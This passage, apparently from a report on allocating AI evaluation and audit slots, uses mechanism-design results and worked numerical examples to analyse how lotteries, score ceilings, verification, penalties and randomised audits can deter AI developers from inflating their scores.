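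In one of their numerical examples, insisting on honesty lowers the value of the selection by 6.25% and raises applicants' total payoff by 144%. In another, with more sharply concave costs, the loss is 4.4% and the gain is 209%. They chose these points because the trade-off most favours honesty there, but applicants' percentage gain exceeded the percentage loss in selection value at every level of gaming ability they plotted.

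They also give a level of concern about the harm from gaming at which preventing all of it is certain to be the best policy. In the running example, the allocator reaches that level if it would accept a developer scoring one point lower in one slot to avoid $200,000 of gaming. The lottery loses about 3.6 points across three slots. At that rate, avoiding $0.7 million of gaming would justify the loss, and the lottery avoids $19.2 million. The theorem assumes concave or linear costs and no shortage of slots, so the rate is only a guide here.

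### Score ceilings

A simpler cap is a ceiling above which points stop counting. This may limit a spending race, since nobody benefits from scoring above the ceiling. But if the allocator still gives the slots to the highest scorers and breaks ties by lot, the ceiling also gives weaker developers a fixed target.

The spending race described earlier already had a ceiling of 100. The next table lowers it. Each row shows one stable outcome.

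| Rule | Developers sharing the three slots | Total spent on gaming | Average true score of those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100 | A to E | $19.2 million | 80.8 |
| Ceiling of 96 | A to F | $20.0 million | 79.3 |
| Ceiling of 90 | A to F | $12.8 million | 79.3 |
| Ceiling of 80 | A to G | $6.0 million | 77.7 |
| Clipped linear, slope 0.02 | A to H, with unequal chances | None | 79.6 |

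Lowering the ceiling from 100 to 96 increases total spending and leaves the allocator with a weaker group. F did not try to reach 100, but it can reach 96 for $4.8 million, less than the $5 million its chance would be worth, so it now competes. The other five save $0.8 million each, or $4 million in total, which is less than F spends.

Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, found the same effect in an all-pay contest between two lobbyists. If they value the prize at *v*₁ and *v*₂, with *v*₁ larger, their total spending without a cap averages

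*v*₂(*v*₁ + *v*₂) / (2*v*₁).

If a cap *m* is less than half of *v*₂, both contestants spend exactly *m* and each wins half the time. Total spending is then 2*m*, which is higher than without the cap if *m* is above *v*₂(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/(4*v*₁).

When two lobbyists value a prize at $8 million and $2 million, their total spending without a cap averages $1.25 million. The lobbyist with the lower value spends nothing three-quarters of the time, because its rival can always outbid it. A cap of $0.9 million stops the rival from outbidding it, so both lobbyists spend the full amount. Total spending rises to $1.8 million, and the lobbyist that values the prize more wins 50% of the time instead of 87.5%.

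Later research narrows the conditions for this. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) shows that in contests with very many contestants and prizes, a binding cap always reduces total spending if costs are linear or concave, but can increase it if costs are convex. With many contestants, each faces nearly the same competition, so a small change in the cap cannot suddenly make a discouraged rival start competing again. Ten developers and three slots are too few to rely on this result, as the ceiling of 96 shows.

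Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, also find that a lower cap can increase spending in a particular contest. But in their model, a lower cap always reduces the spending expected before anyone knows how much the contestants value the prize. This is some reassurance for an allocator setting a ceiling for many future rounds, but not for one that has already seen who is competing.

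Many caps are also soft, meaning contestants can exceed them if they accept a penalty. Kaplan and Wettstein's comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying* argues that soft caps do reduce spending. Che and Gale's reply (2006), also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, counts the penalties as part of the cost. If both contestants have the same costs, the cap does not change the total. If the cap raises the stronger contestant's costs by more, the total rises because the contest becomes closer.

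The reply also considers contestants that switch to a method the cap does not cover. For example, a limit of three private model variants would restrict a company with thirty but not one with two. The larger company could train on questions similar to the test instead, and the smaller one would have more reason to compete.

A limit on slope avoids these problems because it reduces the benefit of each additional point. A ceiling reduces how many additional points are useful to a developer, but it can still leave a very large benefit for gaining enough of them.

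### Limits on ratios and on slots

An allocator could instead limit the ratio between developers' chances, for example to three to one. This guarantees everyone some chance but doesn't prevent jumps. Suppose the allocator favours the top three developers as much as the limit allows. They each have a 56% chance, and the other seven each have 19%. D can still spend $1 million on five points and raise its chance by 37.5 percentage points, which is worth $3.75 million.

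The jump disappears only if the permitted ratio shrinks as the difference between scores shrinks. Goldberg and colleagues examine a version of this rule from differential privacy, a standard for limiting how much a result can reveal about one person's data. The usual standard permits jumps because it allows the same change in the odds whether a score moves by a hundredth of a point or by fifty points. A stricter version prevents them by allowing less change in the odds when the score moves less. But using that version to guarantee smoothness can produce far more regret than the clipped linear lottery, by a factor that grows with the number of slots.

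Ratios are also the wrong measure of the incentive to game. Doubling a 1% chance of a $10 million slot is worth $100,000, while doubling a 40% chance is worth $4 million. A ratio limit treats the two gains as equal. It is better used to guarantee every eligible developer a minimum chance of selection, alongside a separate limit on slope.

A limit on slots per developer reduces the gain from gaming several models' scores at once. Suppose a developer enters four models in a round, each with a 30% chance of a slot, and one set of training examples raises all four scores. At a slope of 0.02, one extra point on every model adds a total of eight percentage points to their chances. That gain is worth $0.8 million, while the gaming costs $0.2 million. If the developer could win only one slot, the extra point would raise its chance of winning by about 2.6 percentage points, worth about $0.26 million.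 Gaming would still pay, so the allocator should limit each developer to one entry as well as one slot.

A limit that covers several rounds also reduces the value of winning early. If a developer can hold one slot a year and has a 30% chance in the second of two rounds, winning the first means giving up a chance worth $3 million. The first slot is then worth a net $7 million, and the allocator could raise the slope in that round to almost 2.9 percentage points. The limit doesn't allow a similar increase in the last round of the year.

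These limits can stop an evaluator from looking at the model that most needs examining. A company whose first model received a slot in March might build a far more dangerous one in September. The allocator could make an exception for urgent cases, provided that it judges urgency without using the score that developers can game.

### The reward for real safety work

Flattening the rule also weakens the reward for making a model safer. Suppose real improvement costs $0.5 million a point. Since a slot is worth $10 million, competing for one covers that cost only if each point raises a developer's chance of getting it by at least five percentage points. But gaming becomes profitable at two percentage points. At five, a real point roughly breaks even and a faked point makes a profit of up to $0.3 million, so a developer interested only in the slot would fake its improvements.

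In general, a slope β rewards real work without rewarding gaming only if

real cost per point < β × *V* ≤ gaming cost per point.

No slope can do this when faking is cheaper than improving. If improving cost $0.1 million a point and faking still cost $0.2 million, any slope above 0.01 and up to 0.02 would work.

In *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, Augias and Perez-Richet (2023) show that the best rule depends on whether effort is real. In their model, where applicants can work to improve a quality that the allocator values but cannot fake it, the best rule is a pass mark that guarantees a prize to everyone who reaches it. This holds even when prizes are scarce, but the pass mark must be higher.

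A randomised rule would encourage applicants above the pass mark to keep improving. But it would also reject some who had already made the effort to improve, and discourage weaker applicants who would have worked to reach a guaranteed prize. Augias and Perez-Richet prove that these losses outweigh the gain when applicants are steadily rarer at higher levels of quality, the effort needed to improve grows with the square of the improvement, and the allocator's benefit rises in proportion to quality.

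The two models therefore lead to nearly opposite rules for the same ranking, depending on what developers do to raise their scores. An allocator has a good case for a pass mark if it believes its inspections are hard to fool, but not if it ranks developers on a public benchmark, because the mark would then mostly reward the easiest way of reaching it.

A flatter rule still helps fund real work. A real point costs the developer $0.5 million, and at a slope of 0.02 it earns back up to $0.2 million. If the developer expects another $0.4 million from fewer failures and more customers, the slot can make the work worthwhile.

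Real improvements may also last longer than fake ones. Suppose a developer competes in five yearly rounds and the allocator replaces the test questions each year. If the developer spends $0.5 million repairing a safeguard, the repair could raise its score in every round, for a gain of $0.175 million a year, or about $0.9 million in total. A developer that memorised the questions would have to spend $0.2 million each year for the same yearly gain. Replacing the questions could therefore make a gentle slope reward real work over time, if the improvement holds up on the new questions.

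If the allocator instead gives priority to the riskiest developers, safety work lowers a developer's chance of a slot, and a steep rule makes the drop larger. If a slot is worth $10 million, a developer that repairs a safeguard and loses 20 percentage points of that chance loses $2 million in expected value. Flattening the rule reduces this loss.

### When some developers can game cheaply

If developers face different gaming costs or value slots differently, the safe slope for developer *i* is its cost per point divided by the value of a slot to it:

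*w* ≤ *c*ᵢ / *V*ᵢ.

Perez-Richet and Skreta show in their appendix that when the allocator can't tell developers apart, a rule that prevents all gaming has to use the smallest of these ratios. A developer that must pay $50,000 to inflate its score by one point and values a slot at $10 million therefore limits the slope to 0.005, as does one that must pay $200,000 a point and values the slot at $40 million.

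Suppose A, B and C are large developers that pay $50,000 a point, and the other seven pay $200,000 a point. In the first two columns of chances below, every developer has the same slope. In the last column, the allocator gives each group its own slope and decides in advance how many slots each group will receive on average.

| Developer | Slope 0.02 for all | Slope 0.005 for all | 0.005 for A to C, 0.02 for the rest |
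|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.5% | 40.3% | 58.5% |
| B | 54.5% | 37.3% | 55.5% |
| C | 46.5% | 35.3% | 53.5% |
| D | 38.5% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| E | 34.5% | 32.3% | 34.5% |
| F | 30.5% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| G | 22.5% | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| H | 6.5% | 25.3% | 6.5% |
| I | 0% | 20.3% | 0% |
| J | 0% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Average true score of those chosen | 79.6 | 73.0 | 79.3 |
| Gaming pays for | A, B and C | Nobody | Nobody |

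Setting one slope for everyone, based on those who can game most easily, shifts chances from A–E to F–J. D and E lose even though they could not have profited from gaming. The allocator also loses, because the average true score falls by 6.6 points. Perez-Richet and Skreta find the same pattern in their model, where, with a fixed number of prizes, easier gaming usually helps low scorers and hurts high scorers.

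Separate slopes recover almost all of the loss. In the last column, the large developers compete only with each other for an average of 1.675 slots, and the rest compete for 1.325. The allocator can't set these shares from the current round's scores, because a developer could then win more slots for its group by gaming. The allocator also needs to sort developers by something they can't fake. Otherwise, a large company could enter through a small subsidiary and get the steeper slope, while still being able to game its score easily.

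Reserved shares can also protect small developers when gaming becomes harder for other applicants. Perez-Richet and Skreta simulate two equal groups competing for prizes that only a fifth of all applicants can win. When gaming becomes harder for the first group, the allocator can rely more on that group's scores and gives it more of the prizes. Members of the second group then have worse chances at every score, although nothing about them has changed. Reserving 80% of the prizes for the second group prevents this, but reserving 20% does not.

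Where separate slopes are impractical, it may be better to let a few developers game than to flatten the rule for everyone. If the allocator keeps a slope of 0.02, A, B and C will spend $2.3 million to raise their scores to 100. The average true score of those chosen then rises to 81.8, because the three developers that can game most cheaply happen to have the highest true scores. If J were the only developer that could game cheaply, it would spend $3 million to reach 100 and have a 76.5% chance of a slot, and the average would fall to 70.4, below the 73.0 under the flatter rule. The allocator could not tell from the scores alone which of these cases it faced, since A and J would both appear at 100.

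## Checking claims and penalising false ones

If A and J both submit a score of 100, an evaluator who works with their models may be able to tell them apart. Most organisations that award scarce prizes have to pay extra to investigate the winners. Here the prize is an evaluation or audit, which already includes some of that checking. If the allocator can also penalise false scores, gaming becomes less attractive and the allocation rule can safely favour high scorers more strongly.

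### When an evaluation exposes a false score

An evaluation exposes an inflated score if it measures the same property again in a way the developer could not prepare for. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests on a public test but only 80% of unpublished ones, its developer probably trained it on the public questions or similar ones. If the developer picked the highest-scoring of many variants, a repeat test also removes any part of the score that was due to luck.

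Many evaluations don't measure what the developer claimed in its application. A test of hacking ability doesn't show whether a developer padded its user count. METR tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that presumably lacked the usual safeguards, so its results would be a poor check on how often the public version refuses. The developer may also have changed the model since it applied. A disappointing evaluation doesn't prove gaming either, since a model can score well on single questions without gaming and still do badly in long conversations.

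The allocator can deal with most of this by reserving perhaps one day in twenty of each slot to repeat the ranking test with new questions. It should also require developers to keep an unaltered copy of the model they submitted.

### Checking before the slots go out

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, studied how to award one prize when several applicants want it and each knows privately how much value the allocator would get from choosing it. The allocator can't charge money, but before awarding the prize it can pay to check any applicant's claim and learn the true value.

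They show that the best rule names one favoured applicant in advance and sets a threshold. Every applicant reports its value, and the allocator subtracts the cost of checking that applicant to get a net value. If no other applicant's net value is above the threshold, the favoured applicant wins without a check. Otherwise, the allocator checks the applicant with the highest net value, and that applicant wins if its claim is true.

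No applicant can gain by lying under this rule, because one that isn't favoured can win only by passing a check, and the favoured applicant's report makes no difference unless a rival is above the threshold. Favouring an applicant saves money because the allocator can skip checks when all the rivals' claims are too low to justify the cost. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) later gave a simpler proof that a threshold rule is best, in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*.

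To set the threshold, the allocator finds the value *t*\* at which checking the favoured applicant is just worth the cost:

E(*t*) = E(max{*t*, *t*\*}) − checking cost.

The threshold is *t*\* minus the checking cost. Suppose true scores are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the allocator values a slot at the developer's true score, and the checking cost is equivalent to 8 points. Then *t*\* is 40 and the threshold is 32, so a rival needs a score above 40 to trigger a check. With nine rivals, at least one will almost always score above 40, so the rule amounts to checking the top claim.

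The best applicant to favour is expensive to check, likely to be valuable, or predictable. Being favoured may be worth little. In one of Ben-Porath and colleagues' examples, the favoured applicant wins only slightly more than 1% of the time. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Bayrak, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) describes rules that favour one applicant as attractive because they are simple and easy to interpret. A public body might still struggle to defend naming a favourite among competing companies.

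Perfect checks before allocation make even a strict cutoff safe. D can spend $1 million to overtake C, but the check exposes it and C keeps the slot. Imperfect checks are much less effective. If a check catches D with probability *q*, D expects to win $10 million × (1 − *q*) by spending $1 million, so *q* has to reach 90% to deter it. D had no chance of winning a slot honestly, so disqualification only denies it the prize it was trying to win.

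### Penalties after the slots go out

A developer can't hand back an evaluation it has already had. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) models this case. The allocator learns the winner's true value afterwards and can then destroy a share *r* of what the prize was worth to the winner. For an evaluation slot, the allocator might do this by withdrawing a certificate or publishing the finding that the score was false.

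If the prize goes to the highest claim, everyone claims the maximum despite the penalty. A weak applicant has almost no chance of winning if it is honest, so it prefers to exaggerate for a better chance at a prize reduced by the penalty. Stronger applicants then have to exaggerate too, and the allocator ends up choosing at random.

To keep applicants honest, the allocator has to give even the weakest something to lose:

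lowest chance ≥ (1 − *r*) × highest chance.

An honest applicant's chance of winning is at least that of the weakest applicant. A liar can get the strongest applicant's chance but keeps only a share 1 − *r* of the prize after the penalty. If the penalty destroys 60% of the prize's value, the weakest applicant must therefore have at least 40% of the strongest one's chance to ensure that applicants gain nothing by lying. A 75% chance of losing 80% of the value has the same effect, because the expected loss is also 60%.

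With many applicants, the best rule is a shortlist. The allocator lists everyone who claims to be above a threshold, along with a random fraction of those below, and draws the winner from the list. For a single prize and ten applicants, this rule is best whenever the penalty takes away no more than 90% of the prize's value. Adding applicants beyond a certain number doesn't help.

With fewer applicants, the allocator should give the prize to the developer with the highest claim but restrict the range of claims. If it accepted only claims from 60 to 85, a developer with a true score of 90 would claim 85 and one with a true score of 40 would claim 60. The allocator would break ties at random and penalise a winner only if its claim was above both 60 and its true score. The two limits reduce the gain from lying enough that the penalty outweighs it.

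Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk say that their results extend to several identical prizes. In the running example, with a 60% penalty, the best choice is to give A to D a 46.9% chance each and the other six 18.8% each. If E lied to join the top group, each of the group's five members would have a 42.9% chance. E would keep only 40% of the value of a slot it won, so lying would be worth the same to it as an honest 17.1% chance. E does better by telling the truth and keeping its 18.8% chance.

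The average true score of those chosen is 74.3, below the 79.6 that the clipped linear lottery achieved without penalties. In this model J can claim a score of 100 for free, whereas in the running example J would have to pay $12 million to reach 100. If developers have to pay for their false scores, an allocator can combine that cost with a penalty.

### Detection times loss

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), combines the two. An institution accepts every applicant whose total score reaches a pass mark. A rejected applicant can reach the mark by improving or by faking one of the measures. The institution announces in advance how likely it is to detect a fake on each measure and what the penalty will be.

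They show that faking stops paying when

probability of detection × loss if detected ≥ gain from faking.

The loss includes the forfeited acceptance as well as any penalty. The gain is what the applicant saves by faking instead of improving, or its whole profit from faking if improving would cost more than acceptance is worth.

In their example, a loan applicant values acceptance at 1 and a detected fake at −1, so being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. The applicant can honestly earn a credential for 0.6 or raise their real income for 0.8, or they can inflate their reported income for 0.3 or their reported assets for 0.2.

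| Chance of detection | Earn the credential | Fake income | Fake assets | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | Fake assets |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | Earn the credential |

A 40% chance of being checked is twice what the institution needs, because faking assets saves the applicant 0.4 compared with earning the credential, and a 20% chance of losing 2 already cancels that saving. If both honest options had cost more than 1, the 40% rate would still have stopped the faking, but the applicant would have given up instead of improving.

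Under a strict cutoff, developer D gains $9 million from gaming. If D loses the $10 million slot and pays a $5 million fine when caught, the allocator has to catch gaming 60% of the time to deter it. Without the fine, the allocator has to catch it 90% of the time, as before.

### A steeper slope for the running example

Penalties are more useful with a lottery, because they have to outweigh only the gain from each extra point. Suppose that checks and fines together impose an expected penalty of $0.3 million per inflated point. Buying the point still costs $0.2 million, so gaming costs $0.5 million a point in total, and the gaming-proof condition allows a slope of

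(0.2 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.05.

Using this slope in the clipped linear lottery gives the following chances:

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.02, no penalty | 66.5% | 54.5% | 46.5% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 30.5% | 22.5% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Slope 0.05, with penalty | 100% | 74% | 54% | 34% | 24% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average true score of those chosen rises from 79.6 to 83.0. The lottery now achieves almost 90% of the improvement over a uniform draw that a strict cutoff would achieve with honest scores, up from about two-thirds.

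The expected penalty has to be $0.3 million a point for every developer, including those unlikely to win. If the allocator checks only winners, a developer with a 10% chance of a slot has only a 10% chance of being checked, so its penalty would need to be about $3 million a point. Ten inflated points would then cost it $30 million, three times what the slot is worth.

A fine of $0.3 million a point, charged only to winners, would not deter F. F could buy five points for $1 million and raise its chance of winning from 14% to 34%. It would still come out about $0.5 million ahead after allowing for the $1.5 million fine it would owe if it won.

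One remedy is to make the rule steeper only where winning, and therefore a check, is likely. If winners pay a fine *f* for each inflated point, the slope at chance *p* can be

(*c* + *f* × *p*) / *V*,

where *c* is the gaming cost per point. With a fine of $0.3 million, the slope rises from 0.02 for developers with almost no chance to 0.05 for those almost certain to win. In the running example, A's chance is 88%, D's is 35% and G's is 13%, and the average true score is 81.6. The allocator thus gets more than half of the improvement without checking any losers.

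To get the rest, it has to check some of them. A higher fine reduces how many:

| Fine per inflated point | Chance of a check that each developer must face | Extra checks per round, on average |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 million | 100% | 7.0 |
| $0.6 million | 50% | 2.8 |
| $1 million | 30% | 1.4 |
| $3 million | 10% | 0.4 |

The last column leaves out the three winners, whose evaluations already include a check. With a $1 million fine, A to D win often enough to need no extra checks, and most of the extra checks are on G to J. An extra check only has to repeat the ranking test, so it should cost far less than a slot.

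### Which measures to check, and how much gaming to tolerate

When the score combines several measures, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the allocator should spend its next dollar on checking the measure where the extra deterrence is worth most, which may not be the measure that developers can inflate most. Suppose spending a little more on benchmark checks would stop four developers that are close to giving up gaming, while spending the same amount on user-count checks would stop none. The money should then go to the benchmark, even if developers can inflate user counts more.

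This advice assumes that developers don't switch from gaming one measure to gaming another. A developer that can game either the benchmark or the user count is deterred only when both are risky to game, so partly protecting each may achieve nothing. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when developers have different sets of options and the number of checks is capped, finding the best way to divide the checks among measures is computationally hard in general. The problem stays manageable with only a few measures, which is another reason to keep the score simple.

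They also show that it can be best to leave some gaming undeterred. Suppose ten developers could each gain $4 million by gaming, and their losses if detected are spread evenly from $8 million to $28 million. Checking each developer half the time would deter all ten. Checking 40% of the time would deter the nine with at least $10 million to lose.

If each check costs $0.5 million and stopping one developer from gaming is worth $0.4 million to the allocator, the 50% rate costs $2.5 million and brings $4 million in benefits. The 40% rate costs $2 million and brings $3.6 million, which leaves the allocator $0.1 million better off than the 50% rate does. Discovering some cheating therefore doesn't mean that the checks have failed. These results come from a model in which everyone who reaches the pass mark wins, so they are only a guide when the number of slots is fixed.

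### False accusations and measurement error

Checks sometimes implicate honest developers. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, checks flag honest applicants as well as fakes, but at a lower rate. Accuracy is highest when checks are just frequent enough to stop gaming. Beyond that point, extra checks only produce more false accusations because there are no gamers left to deter. At a high enough frequency, honest applicants stop applying.

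Frequent checks with small penalties can deter false claims as well as rare checks with large ones. Suppose deterrence requires an expected penalty of $3 million, and a check wrongly implicates 2% of the honest developers it is used on. A 30% chance of a check with a $10 million penalty and a 10% chance of one with a $30 million penalty both provide that deterrence, and both cost an honest developer $60,000 on average. However, a small company might survive losing $10 million but not $30 million.

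Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an institution that ignores the harm to the falsely accused will choose the largest penalty it can and very few checks. Taking that harm into account favours milder penalties and more checks. When the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty doesn't depend on how much there is to gain from gaming, so if slots became more valuable, the allocator should check more often.

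Random error in the scores makes false accusations likely. Suppose the submitted score and the repeat score each have an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so 12% of honest developers would appear to have inflated their scores by at least 5 points. If the allocator charged $1 million for every point by which the repeat score fell short, an honest developer would pay an average of $1.7 million each time it was checked.

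Using longer tests is a better way to reduce false accusations than ignoring larger differences in scores. With four times as many questions in both tests, random error would halve, and a five-point tolerance would wrongly flag only about 1% of honest developers. Ignoring differences of less than ten points on the current tests would also reduce false accusations to about 1%, but a developer that inflated its score by five points would then escape detection 88% of the time, and D needs only five points to overtake C.

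A developer can also exploit the way an allocator combines several tests. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies regulators that see only a model's behaviour on a limited sample of tests, often because of trade secrets. It proves that such a regulator can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if no mixture of non-compliant models counts as compliant.

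Checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a developer needs at least 75 on each of two tests, and has one model that scores 100 and 60 and another that scores 60 and 100, so neither passes. If it sends each question to one of the two at random, the combined service averages 80 on both tests and passes without any improvement to either model. The allocator could prohibit such mixtures, but it would then have to reject some services that meet its requirements. For a repeat test, it can at least require that one fixed version of the model answers every question.

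### Losing future slots

Many allocators can't impose fines, but they can refuse to consider a developer again. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk cite a vendor that made about $106,000 by tampering with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria. The US Agency for International Development barred the vendor from future work.

In the running example, with a slope of 0.05, a five-round ban would cost D about $17 million, because its 34% chance of a slot is worth $3.4 million a round. F, with a 14% chance, would lose $7 million. Buying about 21 points would guarantee F a slot and gain it $4.4 million after costs. The ban therefore deters F if the evaluation exposes the inflation at least 63% of the time.

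The ban does not deter G, which has no chance of a slot when honest and could gain about $5 million by gaming its way to a guaranteed one. After five rounds out, it could do the same again. Giving every eligible developer a minimum chance of a slot would help. With a 10% minimum, a five-round ban would cost G $5 million, roughly what it could gain by gaming.

In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) work out how few checks an allocator needs when it can punish only through future rounds. In each round, the allocator gives one resource to one of *K* participants and may then check how much the winner actually valued it. The allocator can't take the resource back, and it starts without knowing how much participants tend to value the resource.

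Their simplest rule checks winners at a fixed rate, which leads to either many checks or many bad allocations. A second rule adapts its checks to the information gathered so far. Its total loss compared with always choosing the right winner is at most proportional to *K*², however many rounds there are. Over *T* rounds, its expected number of checks is at most proportional to *K*³ × log *T*, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 only doubles that limit.

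The rule has to estimate how often each participant would win if everyone were honest, and participants might try to distort that estimate. Dai and colleagues therefore let participants flag estimates they think are biased, and prove that flagging them is in the participants' interest.

This result is encouraging for systems that allocate something thousands of times, such as computing time. An evaluator with ten developers and a few rounds a year gains little from it, because *K*³ is already 1,000. It would do better to check every winner, since the evaluation itself makes checking easy. The allocator in the model also wants to serve whoever values the resource most, while an evaluator may care more about the public interest.

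Bans also have a drawback that the model leaves out. A developer that falsified its score may be one that outsiders most need to examine, and a ban would end that scrutiny. The allocator could instead bar the developer from slots that lead to a certificate but still select it for enforcement audits.

### What law and goodwill allow

All these models assume that the allocator announces its penalties and then carries them out. A nonprofit evaluator cannot fine anyone. It could ask applicants for a deposit and keep it if their scores prove false, but a deposit large enough to deter a leading company might exclude a small one. A government can impose larger penalties, although statutes limit them and a court may overturn them. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk treat this risk as part of the penalty, so a $10 million fine with a 50% chance of surviving a legal challenge deters as much as a $5 million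 fine that is certain to stand.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Lawrence Chan has remarked that they have to stay on a company's good side, which suggests that some would hesitate to report an inflated score. An evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish may be unable to report it publicly.

The effects of these weaknesses multiply. Suppose a repeat test detects inflation 80% of the time, the evaluator reports 75% of detected cases, and the allocator penalises half of the reported cases. Only 30% of checks on gamed scores then lead to a penalty. If the allocator checks 30% of developers and the fine is $1 million per inflated point, the expected penalty is $90,000 per point instead of $300,000. The safe slope drops from 0.05 to 0.029.

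The allocator can recover some of this by removing discretion. Before the round, every applicant could agree to a repeat test, a published formula for comparing the scores, and a set penalty for each size of shortfall. The evaluator would send the repeat score straight to the allocator, without having to accuse anyone of cheating. The evaluator would still need the developer's cooperation for its next evaluation, so a different organisation should run the repeat test where possible.

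## Selecting developers for audits they would rather avoid

When developers would rather avoid an audit, the incentives reverse. If the allocator audits the developers that look riskiest, a developer gains by looking safer than it is, for example by understating what its model can do.

Ranking developers strictly by risk also lets those lower down know that they won't be audited. If the scores in the running example are risk scores, A, at 90, looks the most dangerous. With three audits, the allocator examines A, B and C, and the other seven know that they can break their commitments undetected until the next ranking. C can avoid its audit by spending $1 million to lower its score by five points.

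### Why audits should be unpredictable

Game theorists call this problem an inspection game. A developer chooses to comply or violate, and an auditor chooses whether to audit. The developer gains *g* by violating but loses *F* if the auditor catches it, where *F* includes any gain it has to give back. The auditor loses *k* by auditing and gains *b* by catching a violation, where *b* is greater than *k*.

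No predictable pair of choices is stable. If the auditor always audits, the developer complies and the audits are a waste of money. If the auditor then stops, the developer violates and auditing becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium both sides choose at random, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. With *q* as the chance of an audit and *v* as the chance of a violation, this means

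*q* × *F* = *g* and *v* × *b* = *k*.

Suppose a developer gains $1 million from a violation and pays an $8 million penalty if caught, while an audit costs $0.5 million and catching a violation is worth $5 million to the auditor. The auditor then audits 12.5% of the time, and the developer violates 10% of the time. Doubling the penalty would halve the audit rate but leave the violation rate at 10%, because the auditor would respond by auditing less.

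The auditor does better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. Any rate above 12.5% makes violating unprofitable, so a developer that cares only about money would always comply. But an auditor that expects to find nothing will be tempted to skip the audits. Giving it a budget it can spend only on audits removes most of that temptation.

Deterrence therefore requires

*q* × *F* ≥ *g*,

which is the condition for deterring false scores, applied to violations. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives the same condition for pollution rules. Oestreich (2012), in *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs*, applies it to Ontario, whose environment ministry could inspect about 5,000 of at least 125,000 facilities a year, or 4%. In Oestreich's example, reporting emissions honestly costs a firm $10,000 in lost business, and the penalty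 for underreporting is $100,000. The expected penalty is only $4,000, so the firm underreports. To deter it, the ministry would need a penalty of $250,000 or two and a half times as many inspections.

The allocator can publish the odds of an audit, but it should keep the result of the draw private until the audit begins. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) compares audit schedules in simulations where firms report strategically. When the firms could no longer see the chosen dates, a random schedule exposed misreporting that it had previously missed.

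### Ten developers and three audits

Suppose the allocator audits A and B, which have the highest reported risks, and picks the third developer at random from the other eight. Each of the eight then has a 12.5% chance of an audit, so the penalty for a violation must be at least eight times the gain from it. If a developer saves $1.5 million by breaking a commitment, the penalty must be at least $12 million. If the allocator instead picked all three at random from the ten developers, each would have a 30% chance of an audit, and a $5 million penalty would be enough.

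The uniform draw is the cheapest deterrent when every developer has the same amount to gain and faces the same penalty. Suppose instead that A and B would each gain $6 million by violating, the other eight would gain $1.5 million, and the penalty is $10 million. Deterring A and B requires a 60% chance of an audit each, and deterring the others requires 15% each. These chances add up to 2.4 audits, so the allocator can deter all ten with the three it has. In general, it can deter everyone if

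Σ *g*ᵢ / *F*ᵢ ≤ *K*,

where *K* is the number of audits. How it spreads the audits makes a large difference:

| Rule | Chance of an audit | Developers deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Strict risk ranking | 100% for A to C, 0% for the rest | A, B and C |
| Two ranked, one drawn | 100% for A and B, 12.5% for the rest | A and B |
| One ranked, two drawn | 100% for A, 22.2% for the rest | All except B |
| Uniform draw | 30% for everyone | C to J |
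| Weighted draw with a floor | 75% for A and B, 18.75% for the rest | All ten |

The weighted draw gives every developer a minimum probability of selection and adds to it for developers with higher reported risk. The draw works because A and B don't need to be certain of an audit to be deterred. The allocator might still audit A every time if a failure at A could be catastrophic, since an audit can find an accidental problem as well as deter a deliberate one. That would leave only two audits for the other nine developers.

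The weighted draw has the usual problem that the chance of an audit jumps between groups. B can leave the high-risk group by spending $1 million to take five points off its risk score. If hosting an audit costs even an honest developer $3 million in staff time and exposed secrets, cutting the chance of an audit from 75% to 18.75% saves B about $1.7 million on average. The gaming-proof condition therefore applies in reverse, and each point taken off a risk score should lower the chance of an audit by no more than the cost of removing that point divided by the audit's cost to the developer.

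For an honest developer, that limit is 0.2/3, or 6.7 percentage points. For a developer that would also have to pay the $10 million penalty, it is only 1.5 points, because a developer with something to hide will pay more to avoid an audit. A clipped linear lottery with that slope and a 10% floor gives A a 57% chance of an audit, B 48%, and I and J 10% each. Nobody gains by deflating its score, but A and B are below the 60% needed to deter violations.

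A higher penalty solves this, even though it also makes avoiding an audit more valuable. At $14 million, the safe slope drops to just under 1.2 percentage points. With an 11% floor, A has a 52% chance of being audited and B has a 45% chance, both above the 43% now needed to deter them. If the law caps the penalty at $10 million, the allocator needs a risk measure that is harder to deflate, such as a test that the auditor runs itself.

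### Making past results count

An allocator can also base a developer's chance of being audited on what earlier audits found. *Regulatory dealing* describes the puzzle that got economists interested in this approach. Firms complied with environmental regulations much of the time, even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying.

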